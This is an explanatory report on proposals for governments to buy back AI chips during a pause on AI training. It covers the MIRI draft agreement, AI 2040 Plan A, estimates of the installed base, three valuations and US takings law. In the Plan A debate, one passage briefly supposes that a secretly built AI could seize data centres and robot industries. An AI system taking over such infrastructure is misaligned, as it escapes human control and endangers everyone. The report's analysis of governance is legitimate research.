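# Government buybacks of AI chips: costs, incentives and lessons from nuclear and vehicle programmes

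## What a chip buyback is and who has proposed one

An AI chip buyback is a programme in which a government pays the owners of AI chips to hand them over. The sale may be voluntary, as in a police gun buyback, or compulsory, as when a state buys land for a road. No government has run one. The idea appears in a small body of writing, mostly from 2025 and 2026, about how states could halt or cap the training of more capable AI models (a "pause") and what they would then do with the chips that private and foreign owners already hold.

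AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built mainly to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The H100 is very different from the chips in household devices. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts its price at $40,000 and reports an estimate that training a leading model on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. A buyback could therefore exclude laptops and phones.

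The same AI chip can train a new model or run a finished one to answer users' requests (inference). This makes it harder for a government to stop training while keeping today's chatbots and coding tools.

### Why a pause has to reach chips already sold

Only a handful of factories make AI chips, so governments could control new supply fairly easily. The installed base, meaning every AI chip already sold and still usable, is harder to control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that these older chips still matter even though new ones soon outnumber them. In their view the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so even a small share of the total is dangerous if it is enough for a dangerous training run. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),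 a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, as a threat to human survival.

Their figures show how little time an intact stock needs. They propose to forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary steps of arithmetic in a computation), and their timings imply that one H100 performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second. A cluster of N chips then reaches the limit in

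10^24 / (N × 10^15) = 10^9 / N seconds,

which is under three hours for 100,000 chips and about two years for sixteen. A run of that size would not produce superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation. Still, for the owner of a large working data centre the hardware would be no obstacle at all.

Arms-control specialists use "breakout time" to mean how long a state would need to succeed after deciding to break an agreement. A state with idle chips in working data centres could restart training at once. A state with chips but no data centres would need some months to build them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for one at gigawatt scale allows twelve. Scher and colleagues think a state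 with neither chips nor the factories to make them might need a decade or more.

Idle chips can also become effectively more powerful. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace through a three-year pause, each stored chip could do as much at the end as 27 could at the start. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as hardware.

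### Destruction, storage and continued use

After buying a chip, the government could destroy it, lock it away, or keep it running in a monitored facility, which is a declared data centre where inspectors can check which chips are present and what they are doing.

Destroying the chips lengthens breakout time the most, provided chip factories also stop, since otherwise new chips would replace the old ones. It also ends every harmless use of the hardware. That is a serious drawback if governments expect to lift the pause some day, as most of them probably would. Finke observes that most proposed limits on AI development are meant to be temporary, because broad restrictions forgo the technology's benefits.

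Storing chips stops both training and inference while it lasts, but keeps open the option of a restart. Guards also have less to check than inspectors who must tell one kind of computation from another. But the stored chips are also a strategic reserve. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique from the research organisation Forethought, examines Plan A, a scenario for a US–Chinese slowdown. In that scenario, the United States holds 35 percent of the world's computing capacity in 2040 and China holds 20 percent. Countries also keep some chips in cold storage in the same proportions as before the deal, with 80 percent American and 8 percent Chinese. If the deal collapsed and both sides lost their working data centres, China's capacity would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. Negotiators would have to agree on how much each side's stored chips count.

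Continued use under inspection disrupts society least, because hospitals, firms and ordinary users keep their AI services. But it also makes it easiest to resume training. Inspectors have to be able to see what the chips are doing, and someone has to be willing to act when they report a violation.

None of these outcomes requires a purchase. A state could order an owner to switch chips off or move them into an inspected building, and let the owner keep title to them. Payment is one way to get the owner's cooperation, and the law may require it if the chips are to be destroyed.

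### Payment in the MIRI draft agreement

The most precise proposal for paying owners is a short passage in an appendix to Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, published in November 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would confine every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a training run requires approval, and two years to reach the level at which training is forbidden.

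The passage titled "Storage and Compensation Programs" describes three methods governments can use. They can buy chips outright and place them in monitored clusters. They can let owners keep control of chips held in a monitored facility and offer inducements such as subsidised electricity. They can also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that officials can certify their destruction and nobody repairs them to use in secret. The passage marks only broken chips for destruction, and working chips that a government bought would keep running under inspection.

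Scher and colleagues rate eleven tools, from satellite images to sting operations, on how useful they are for rounding up clusters of different sizes within a country. Their ratings for payment are below, along with the time each cluster needs to reach the forbidden training level and the deadline for registering it.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | Usefulness of payment |
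|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 | no role |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 | no role |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | somewhat useful, not reliable |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | very useful |
| 1 | 32 years | never | no role |

Payment gets its good ratings for small clusters, probably because the agreement requires the most of their owners and the state has the least power to compel them. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move to a secure site, which takes the owner time and money, and the smallest are the hardest for the authorities to find. Data centres above 10,000 can mostly stay where they are and keep serving customers, with cameras, seals and inspectors added, and their owners could hardly conceal them anyway.

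For international verification, by contrast, payment is rated somewhat useful at every size from 16 to 100,000, perhaps because a compensation scheme gives a government an inventory it can share with foreign inspectors.

Scher and colleagues do not expect money alone to be enough. Their agreement also makes reporting mandatory for every cluster above the threshold, and they doubt that voluntary submission could give enough assurance. Some owners would refuse, they argue, and even if none did, the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues do think that storage and compensation could account for a large fraction of the domestic effort. This fits with the blank cells at the top of the table if "effort" means the number of clusters. The great majority of AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so such a scheme could deal with many owners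 and still cover only a small part of the world's computing power.

### Buyouts and a mark-up for stray chips

The AI safety researcher David Krueger went further in April 2026, arguing that governments should dismantle the whole supply chain for AI computing: the chips, the factories that make them, and the makers of the specialised machines those factories use. He mentioned government buyouts to compensate the companies involved, and buybacks to reward people who hand over unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up".

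The new part of Krueger's proposal is the premium over market value. The MIRI draft uses payment to make compliance easier for owners who must move their chips. Krueger's premium is meant to bring in chips that the authorities have lost track of, whose holders might not come forward for a fair price. He offered it as one element in a broad sketch, with no figures and no rule for distinguishing untracked chips from those bought recently to sell to the government.

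He favours removing the hardware altogether because he expects that, if chips stay in circulation and dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, governments will slide towards mass surveillance to make sure nobody is building it. Physical removal would also require some surveillance, mainly of people with experience in the industry, but far less. He also thinks the approach becomes less effective with each year of delay, as chips and the knowledge of how to make them spread.

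### Plan A: track the chips and keep using them

The best-known alternative to these proposals does not include a general purchase of chips. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year account of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the proposal as slowing AI down so that the world is ready when it comes. The authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

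Under the plan Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and ensure that old and new chips go to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. According to Hamamoto's summary in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), training pauses at the start while inference continues. Later, the training of larger models resumes under a common ceiling, and the world's stock of chips grows enormously.

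Plan A includes a small payment scheme. According to Hamamoto's summary, about 1 percent of computing capacity cannot be traced through sales records, and satellite images locate half of that. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. The scheme's role is similar to that of Krueger's mark-up, but Plan A leaves nearly all chips with their owners.

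*AI 2040* proposes keeping the chips in use because its authors do not expect a deal to last. Alexander points to the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow, which held for decades and then lapsed, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. A pause that ends with nothing learned only postpones the race, so the authors would use the time to run AI systems of up to expert human level, under guard, on safety research. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that they put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent.

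That same figure can support the opposite policy, as a reader argued in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. If the deal will probably break, he reasoned, the break should be made less dangerous. He suggested that the United States, its allies and China could destroy a large part of the existing GPUs, along with the factories and lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and compensate the companies. Rebuilding would then take 10 to 20 years even if everyone started at full speed, leaving time to revive the agreement. Another reader suggested buying GPUs back to destroy them or use them for scientific simulation, and halting production while the rest wore out.

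One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about covert projects. A secret programme with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else would have vastly more, but it might be far ahead of anyone in a world that had scrapped its chips. He imagined negotiations over a safe restart lasting into the 2040s while the hidden team improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and approached superintelligence alone.

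He is right about the relative size. In Plan A, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so 100,000 hidden chips would be less than two millionths of the total. After a thorough buyback and destruction, the same chips could be the largest working stock in the world.

The reader was not persuaded. He put the chance that spies would discover such a project above 70 percent, and expected that states which had just blown up their own factories would bomb it. He added that GPUs mostly fail after about five years of use and that the hidden team could not buy replacements. He also thought that Plan A gave a cheat more resources to exploit, since a secretly built AI could seize some of the huge data centres and robot industries that the plan allows to grow. A third participant objected that fear of AI would not make the great powers comply, because each could still gain by building something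 slightly more powerful than the treaty allowed, however low the limit.

I don't think the exchange is settled, since much of it depends on guesses about espionage and political resolve. But it does show a problem with destroying chips that a buyback would share. The more chips a programme removes, the more each missed chip is worth.

### Purchase or monitored private ownership

If chips stay with their owners, governments avoid a very large purchase bill, firms keep their customers, and an owner whose small cluster moves to an inspected site can go on using it remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues chose this approach even though they are deeply worried about superintelligence. They concede that keeping the chips would make breakout quicker, and that decommissioning them would give other states much longer to intervene. They are optimistic that strong verification,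 with the political will to enforce it, would be enough.

Scher and colleagues' draft tries to recover some of the benefit of destroying chips when a state withdraws. The state must give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, either surrender its covered clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. This depends on the cooperation of a government that has decided to leave. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

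Forethought argues against keeping a large stock of chips because it would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Plan A estimates that ten times more computing power would make a runaway cycle of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. In its scenario, capacity grows a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. A breakdown in 2033 would therefore set off a cycle 25 times faster than the one the deal prevented, and a breakdown in 2040 one about 600 times faster. Much of this danger comes from growth during the deal, so it would be smaller if a pause froze the stock at its present size. Forethought also argues that valuable hardware acquires defenders and becomes very hard to get rid of later, which applies to a frozen stock too. Governments that start with few chips can add more when they learn that it is safe, whereas governments that start with many can only reduce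 the stock by scrapping data centres that people have come to rely on.

This argument supports acting early, and buying the chips is one way to do that without ruining their owners. It gives less support to buying in particular, because a government that buys chips and keeps them running moves them from companies to a state without changing breakout time. Plan A and the MIRI team both treat states as the parties to suspect of secret projects, so foreign inspectors would need the same access to chips a government had bought as to anyone else's.

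## How many chips there are and what buying them would cost

By early December 2026, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 50 million H100s. Buying them all would cost a government about $740 billion to $1.1 trillion, depending on how it valued used chips. These illustrative figures combine published estimates of sales and prices with assumptions about depreciation and rents. All such totals are labelled "own arithmetic" below.

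### The size of the installed base

Chip makers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so the public figures are estimates, mostly from the research institute Epoch AI. It estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of those were running, assuming a chip takes three months to get from sale to operation.

The database behind these totals, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI companies now use widely. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the ratings are based on specifications, two chips with the same rating can perform differently in practice.

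Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else, and it publishes its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides by price:

chips sold = (revenue × the model's share of revenue) / average price

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Uncertainty about prices explains part of the difference. Huang's round figure of $100 billion for all Hopper sales implies $25,000 a chip, whereas Epoch AI's split of the revenue implies about $30,000.

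There is less evidence on other makers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue and the chips' price from production costs plus a likely profit margin. For Huawei it relies on outside analysts, and it has least confidence in its figures for Amazon. In most of its 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI leaves out smaller makers and does not subtract retired chips, though retirements matter little because most of the stock is so new.

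*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

These rates allow a rough update to the present. Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, based on the same kind of data, puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's sales are 26 percent larger than the previous quarter's. Sales from January to early December 2026 then total 30 million, which brings the stock to 50 million (own arithmetic). Li's growth rate gives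 a similar figure, 52 million at the end of the year.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites had a combined capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents in July, about 27 percent of the world's deployed total. That would put the total at 44 million by midsummer, compared with 33 million from the extrapolation. But Liang's count includes sites still under construction, so it probably overstates the total. Given Epoch AI's intervals and the uncertainty added by extrapolating, the true figure for December could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 70 million.

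### Who owns the chips, where they are and how old they are

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the beginning of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). A government could therefore buy most of the stock from these five companies.

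Most of the companies that train the leading models are not among those sellers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the leading developers were using in December 2025: 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence division and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together they used 6.1 million, or under 40 percent of the chips then running (own arithmetic). The rest served other cloud customers and products such as search, advertising and content recommendation.

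Most of the money in a buyback would therefore pay for chips that no frontier developer was using, although their owners could switch them to training. The developers with the most to lose from a pause would receive little directly, because the payment would go to the companies that rent them the chips.

Most of the chips are also located in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, and neither estimate covers the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

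According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of their computing capacity, because it relies more on weaker models. If a buyback paid a flat sum per chip, Chinese owners would therefore get nearly twice the share of the money they would get if it paid by capacity.

Rapid growth keeps the stock of chips young. The table below divides the stock by year of sale, using the growth rates above. The 2025 price is an assumed average for Hopper and Blackwell chips. Hopper chips were more expensive for their capacity. Ages are as of early December 2026.

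| Year of sale | Main chips | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of stock | Average age (years) | Price per H100-equivalent when new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Nvidia A100 and H100 | 1.5 | 3% | 3.5 | $30,000 |
| 2024 | Nvidia H100 and H200, Google TPUs | 5.3 | 11% | 2.4 | $28,000 |
| 2025 | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, Google TPUs | 13.2 | 26% | 1.4 | $18,000 |
| 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell, Google TPUs | 30 | 60% | 0.4 | $17,200 |

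*Own arithmetic from Epoch AI's sales, growth and price estimates.*

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is barely part of the stock yet. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. But Google's part of the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter's shipments.

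### The price of a new replacement

The simplest way to value the stock is to ask what the same computing power would cost new:

value = N × p / r

N is the stock in H100-equivalents, p is the price of a current chip, and r is that chip's capacity measured in H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, the later version of Blackwell, cost $38,000 to $49,000 in 2025, with a midpoint of about $43,000. By Nvidia's specifications, it is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The replacement price is therefore $17,200 per H100-equivalent, and buying the whole stock of 50 million H100-equivalents at that price would cost $860 billion (own arithmetic).

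Multiplying the 50 million H100-equivalents by the price of an H100 gives a total that is much too high. H100-equivalents measure computing power, and most of the stock consists of newer chips that cost less per unit of computing power. An H100 cost about $25,600 in 2025, which would put the total at $1.3 trillion. The $40,000 that Alexander quotes would put it at $2 trillion.

The $860 billion figure could be too high or too low. It treats every chip as if it came from Nvidia, which keeps about three quarters of a GPU's price as gross margin. Google pays Broadcom a smaller margin on its TPUs, so replacing Google's quarter of the stock might cost Google a good deal less. But the figure also uses 2025 prices, and chips have since become scarcer, which could make it too low. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington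 think tank, describes factories working at full capacity and a memory shortage so severe that some prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. The center expected supply to stay tight until at least the end of 2026.

Chips are also too scarce for anyone to replace the stock at this price in practice. Even at the sales rate of late 2026, about 11 million H100-equivalents a quarter, makers would need more than a year to produce 50 million. At that rate, each month that governments spend negotiating adds nearly 4 million H100-equivalents to the stock and about $65 billion to the cost of buying it (own arithmetic).

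### Book value after depreciation

Companies record equipment in their accounts at its purchase price and write it down as it ages. Under straight-line depreciation, the usual method, a machine loses the same amount of value every year until it reaches zero. The value of the stock is then a sum over the years of sale:

value = Σ N_k × p_k × (1 − a_k / L)

For each year k, N_k is the number of H100-equivalents sold, p_k is their price when new, and a_k is their age. L is the useful life, and chips older than L count as zero.

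The total depends on L, the assumed life of a chip. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years, and the large cloud companies mostly write off their servers over five or six. With a five-year life, the total is about $740 billion, or $14,700 per H100-equivalent (own arithmetic). The 30 million H100-equivalents from 2026 keep 92 percent of their purchase price and account for about $475 billion of this. Those from 2025 keep 72 percent and account for $171 billion, those from 2024 account for $77 billion, and the oldest chips account for $14 billion. A three-year life reduces the total to $600 billion, and a six-year life raises it to $770 billion.

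Depreciation takes only about a seventh off the replacement price, because three fifths of the stock is less than a year old. If sales stopped tomorrow, the gap would widen quickly, because on a five-year schedule the chips would lose a fifth of their original price for each year that governments spent negotiating a purchase.

### Future earnings, and why age is a poor guide to value

An owner who is asked to sell will think mainly about the income the chip would have brought in. The present value of that income is

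value = N × Σ [R × (1 − f)^(t−1) − c] / (1 + d)^t, for t = 1 to T

R is the first year's rental income per H100-equivalent, f is the share by which rents fall each year, c is annual running costs, and T is the remaining years of use. The discount rate, d, reduces the value of later income because money now is worth more than money later.

OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of rents. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Its capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, so it used about a million on average. That comes to $17,000 per H100-equivalent for the year, or just under $2 an hour (own arithmetic). If owners rent out 80 percent of their capacity at $2 an hour, R is about $14,000.

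The other inputs are assumptions. Running costs of $3,000 a year would cover about $1,000 of electricity plus space, maintenance and staff. A discount rate of 10 percent is ordinary for a business investment with some risk. The average chip is about a year old, which leaves four years of a five-year life. The assumed fall in rents of 25 percent a year matches the rate at which the purchase price of capacity fell between the H100 of 2023 and the GB300 of 2025.

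After costs, a chip earns $11,000 in the first year, $7,500 in the second, $4,900 in the third and $2,900 in the fourth. The present value of these earnings is about $21,800 per H100-equivalent, or $1.1 trillion for the whole stock (own arithmetic). A chip earns nothing outside a server, so this figure includes the value of the server and its network connections. The per-chip estimate is within the range Apple reportedly paid for complete GB300 racks, which was $51,000 to $55,000 per chip, or $20,000 to $22,000 per H100-equivalent.

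The assumption about falling rents matters more than any other. It would have been safe for most of the history of computing, because better hardware kept pushing down the price of older hardware. But CNAS found that the H100 rented for more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Demand for AI had grown fast enough to outweigh the arrival of better chips. Meta told investors that it would keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get enough new servers. If rents held steady for four years, the stock of chips would be worth $1.7 trillion (own arithmetic).

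A chip's age can be a poor guide to its value. An H100 bought in early 2023 for about $30,700 would have a book value of around $7,400 by December 2026 under a five-year depreciation schedule. Rented out at $2 an hour, it would earn more than that over the next twelve months, after running costs. An owner offered book value would do better to keep the chip for another year, if the law allowed it.

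Newer chips can also be worth more than their rating in H100-equivalents. Li estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and recent chips have improved in all three. A flat price per H100-equivalent would therefore tend to underpay owners of the newest hardware.

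The high rents of spring 2026 may not last. CNAS expects that supply will catch up with demand, but that this will take years. Demand could also weaken. C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has said that he is "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI is real. If all rents fell by a quarter, the earnings value would drop by 36 percent, to $700 billion, because running costs would stay the same. If rents halved, it would drop to $310 billion (both figures are this report's own calculations).

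A pause would change chip rents. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and a ban on training would free much of that capacity for other work, pushing rents down. But if chip factories stopped too, no cheaper new chips would compete with those already in use, which would help keep rents up. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

### The totals compared

The table compares the three valuations with two spending figures. According to CNAS, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year.

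| Valuation | Per H100-equivalent | Total | Range | Relative to the five firms' 2026 capital spending | Relative to annual US federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New replacement | $17,200 | $860 billion | $530 billion to $1.4 trillion | 1.2 times | 12% |
| Book value, five-year life | $14,700 | $740 billion | $600 to $770 billion | 1.1 times | 11% |
| Future earnings | $21,800 | $1.1 trillion | $310 billion to $1.7 trillion | 1.6 times | 16% |

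*All own arithmetic, for a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents. The range for replacement varies the size of the stock (35 to 70 million) and the GB300's price. The range for book value varies the useful life from three to six years, and the range for earnings runs from an immediate halving of rents to steady rents.*

The central totals differ by less than the width of the ranges around them, so uncertainty about the market affects the total at least as much as the choice of method does. The method would depend on whether a court, an official or an auction sets the price.

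Buying the whole stock would be an enormous expense for a single programme, but a large country could afford it, since five companies are spending nearly as much in one year. Those companies expect a return, though. A government would get no money back if it destroyed the chips, but it could recover part of the cost by keeping them running and renting them out. The US government would probably not pay for everything. If each country paid for the chips on its own territory, the US share at replacement prices would be about $620 billion, or 9 percent of a year's federal spending (own arithmetic).

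### What a chip price leaves out

The replacement price and book value above cover only the chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s, including some networking, sells for about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone. The addition can be similar for a whole cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, at $7 billion, or $35,000 for each of its 200,000 H100s and H200s.

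Worldwide spending supports a figure in between. The market research firm IDC put investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Dividing that by the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold that year gives about $24,000 each, compared with a chip price of perhaps $18,000 (own arithmetic).

Buying the buildings and power supply as well would cost much more. The Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has a capacity of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly three times the replacement price of the chips. At that rate, buying all the world's AI data centres would cost $2.5 trillion (own arithmetic). The true average is probably lower, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips,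 and newer chips fit more computing power into the same building.

A government could buy the chips without the buildings, but this would leave the owners with halls designed for equipment they no longer had, and often with long contracts to buy electricity. The power connection might still be worth something to a factory or an ordinary data centre. The cooling systems, high-density wiring and networking equipment would be harder to reuse. Nvidia alone sold about $20 billion of networking equipment in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year.

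Joint ownership and loans are a further complication. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that its figures show who controls the chips and should not be used as a guide to companies' assets. A technology company and outside investors own some data centres jointly, often through a separate company set up for the project. Other data centres belong to one company but are collateral for its debts. Such arrangements are likely to become more common, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the five large firms' capital spending would overtake their cash flow from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

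A lender with a claim on the chips has to release it before the government can take them free of debt. If the government paid less than the outstanding loan, the borrower would still owe the difference, without the machines that earned the money to repay it. Paying only book value makes a shortfall more likely, because owners can borrow against expected rents well above book value. The five giants could absorb such a loss, but it could bankrupt a smaller cloud company that had borrowed heavily to buy GPUs. The lenders would have reason to fight the purchase as hard as the owner.

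### Buying only the small clusters

A programme could be far cheaper if it bought only clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, where Scher and colleagues consider payment most useful, and relied on inspection for larger ones. Its cost would depend on how much of the world's computing power is in these smaller clusters, and there is little good evidence on that.

The best public data come from Pilz and colleagues, who collected details of about 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. The MIRI draft fits its distribution of cluster sizes to these data. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and it includes a system only if it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system when it started up. In March 2025, when Colossus was the leading system, that threshold was roughly 2,000 H100s. Any curve fitted to recent systems therefore has to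 be extended to smaller sizes to reach the range where the buyback would operate.

Coverage is also uneven above that threshold. Epoch AI, which maintains the data, estimates that the data include 20 to 37 percent of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips made for China. The data cover 43 percent of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's.

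Ownership figures give a rough upper limit on the share of capacity in small clusters. At the end of 2025 the five large American firms held 71 percent of the world's capacity, Chinese customers a little over 5 percent and xAI about 3 percent. That leaves around 20 percent for everyone else, including cloud companies such as CoreWeave that run very large sites. The big firms and Chinese customers also have some small clusters, but it would be surprising if clusters below 1,000 held more than a tenth of the total.

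One percent of the stock is 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $8.6 billion at replacement price. Buying 2 percent of the stock would cost $17 billion, 5 percent $43 billion, and 10 percent $86 billion (all own arithmetic). The $43 billion equals about three weeks of the five firms' capital spending and 0.6 percent of annual federal spending.

The actual price per unit of capacity would probably be higher. Universities and small companies are likely to have older chips than the largest companies do, and they don't get the same discounts. In public price listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the middle case would cost $88 billion. A mark-up like the one Krueger proposes would add to that, as would the cost of dealing with many sellers. If the average cluster had 100 H100-equivalents, the government would have to visit, inventory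 and pay for 25,000 clusters in the middle case.

That is still about a tenth of the price of the whole stock, but the purchase would remove only about a twentieth of the world's computing power. The other 47 million or so H100-equivalents would stay in larger clusters, the biggest of which could reach the draft agreement's training limit within hours. A small-cluster programme therefore saves money only if governments can inspect the large data centres well enough to leave them in private hands.

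## How the price would be set

A government could set the price of a chip in three ways. It could seize the chip by law and let a court decide what the owner should receive. It could publish a price list and wait for sellers. Or it could hold a reverse auction, in which owners compete by naming the lowest payment they would accept. Seizure can cover every chip that officials can find, but courts work slowly. Price lists and auctions avoid most of the litigation, but some owners will decline to sell.

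### Compulsory purchase under American law

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, a power called eminent domain. Scher and colleagues name the clause as a possible way for the US to move chips into monitored facilities. The government would take the chips by eminent domain and pay their owners.

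Most takings cases concern land, but the most useful one for chips, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), concerns raisins. To keep surplus raisins off the open market, a federal scheme required growers to hand over 47 percent of their crop in one year and 30 percent in the next, without payment. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and officials fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court sided with the Hornes, ruling that the government must pay for a car it takes just as it pays for a house. It would therefore have to pay for GPUs too, normally at their market value at the time of the taking.

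The ruling also limits how a government could design a buyback. The growers had kept a right to any profit from the surrendered raisins, but the Court still found a taking and counted that right only as part of the payment. A government that took chips, rented them out and promised the owners a share would therefore owe them the rest of the chips' value. The Court also did not accept that growers could be required to give up some raisins in exchange for permission to sell the others. By the same reasoning, officials probably could not require a cloud company to surrender a third of its chips to keep running the rest.

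The government might still have to pay owners even if it ordered them to destroy their own chips, to judge by the litigation over bump stocks. Bump stocks are attachments that use a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018, a year after a gunman in Las Vegas used them to kill 58 people, the Justice Department classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment.

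In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), bump stock owners sued for compensation and lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Congress had banned the possession of new machine guns in 1986, before any of their bump stocks existed, and the owners accepted that the rule treating bump stocks as machine guns was a valid reading of that ban. The court concluded that the ban had always limited their title, so the government had taken nothing that belonged to them.

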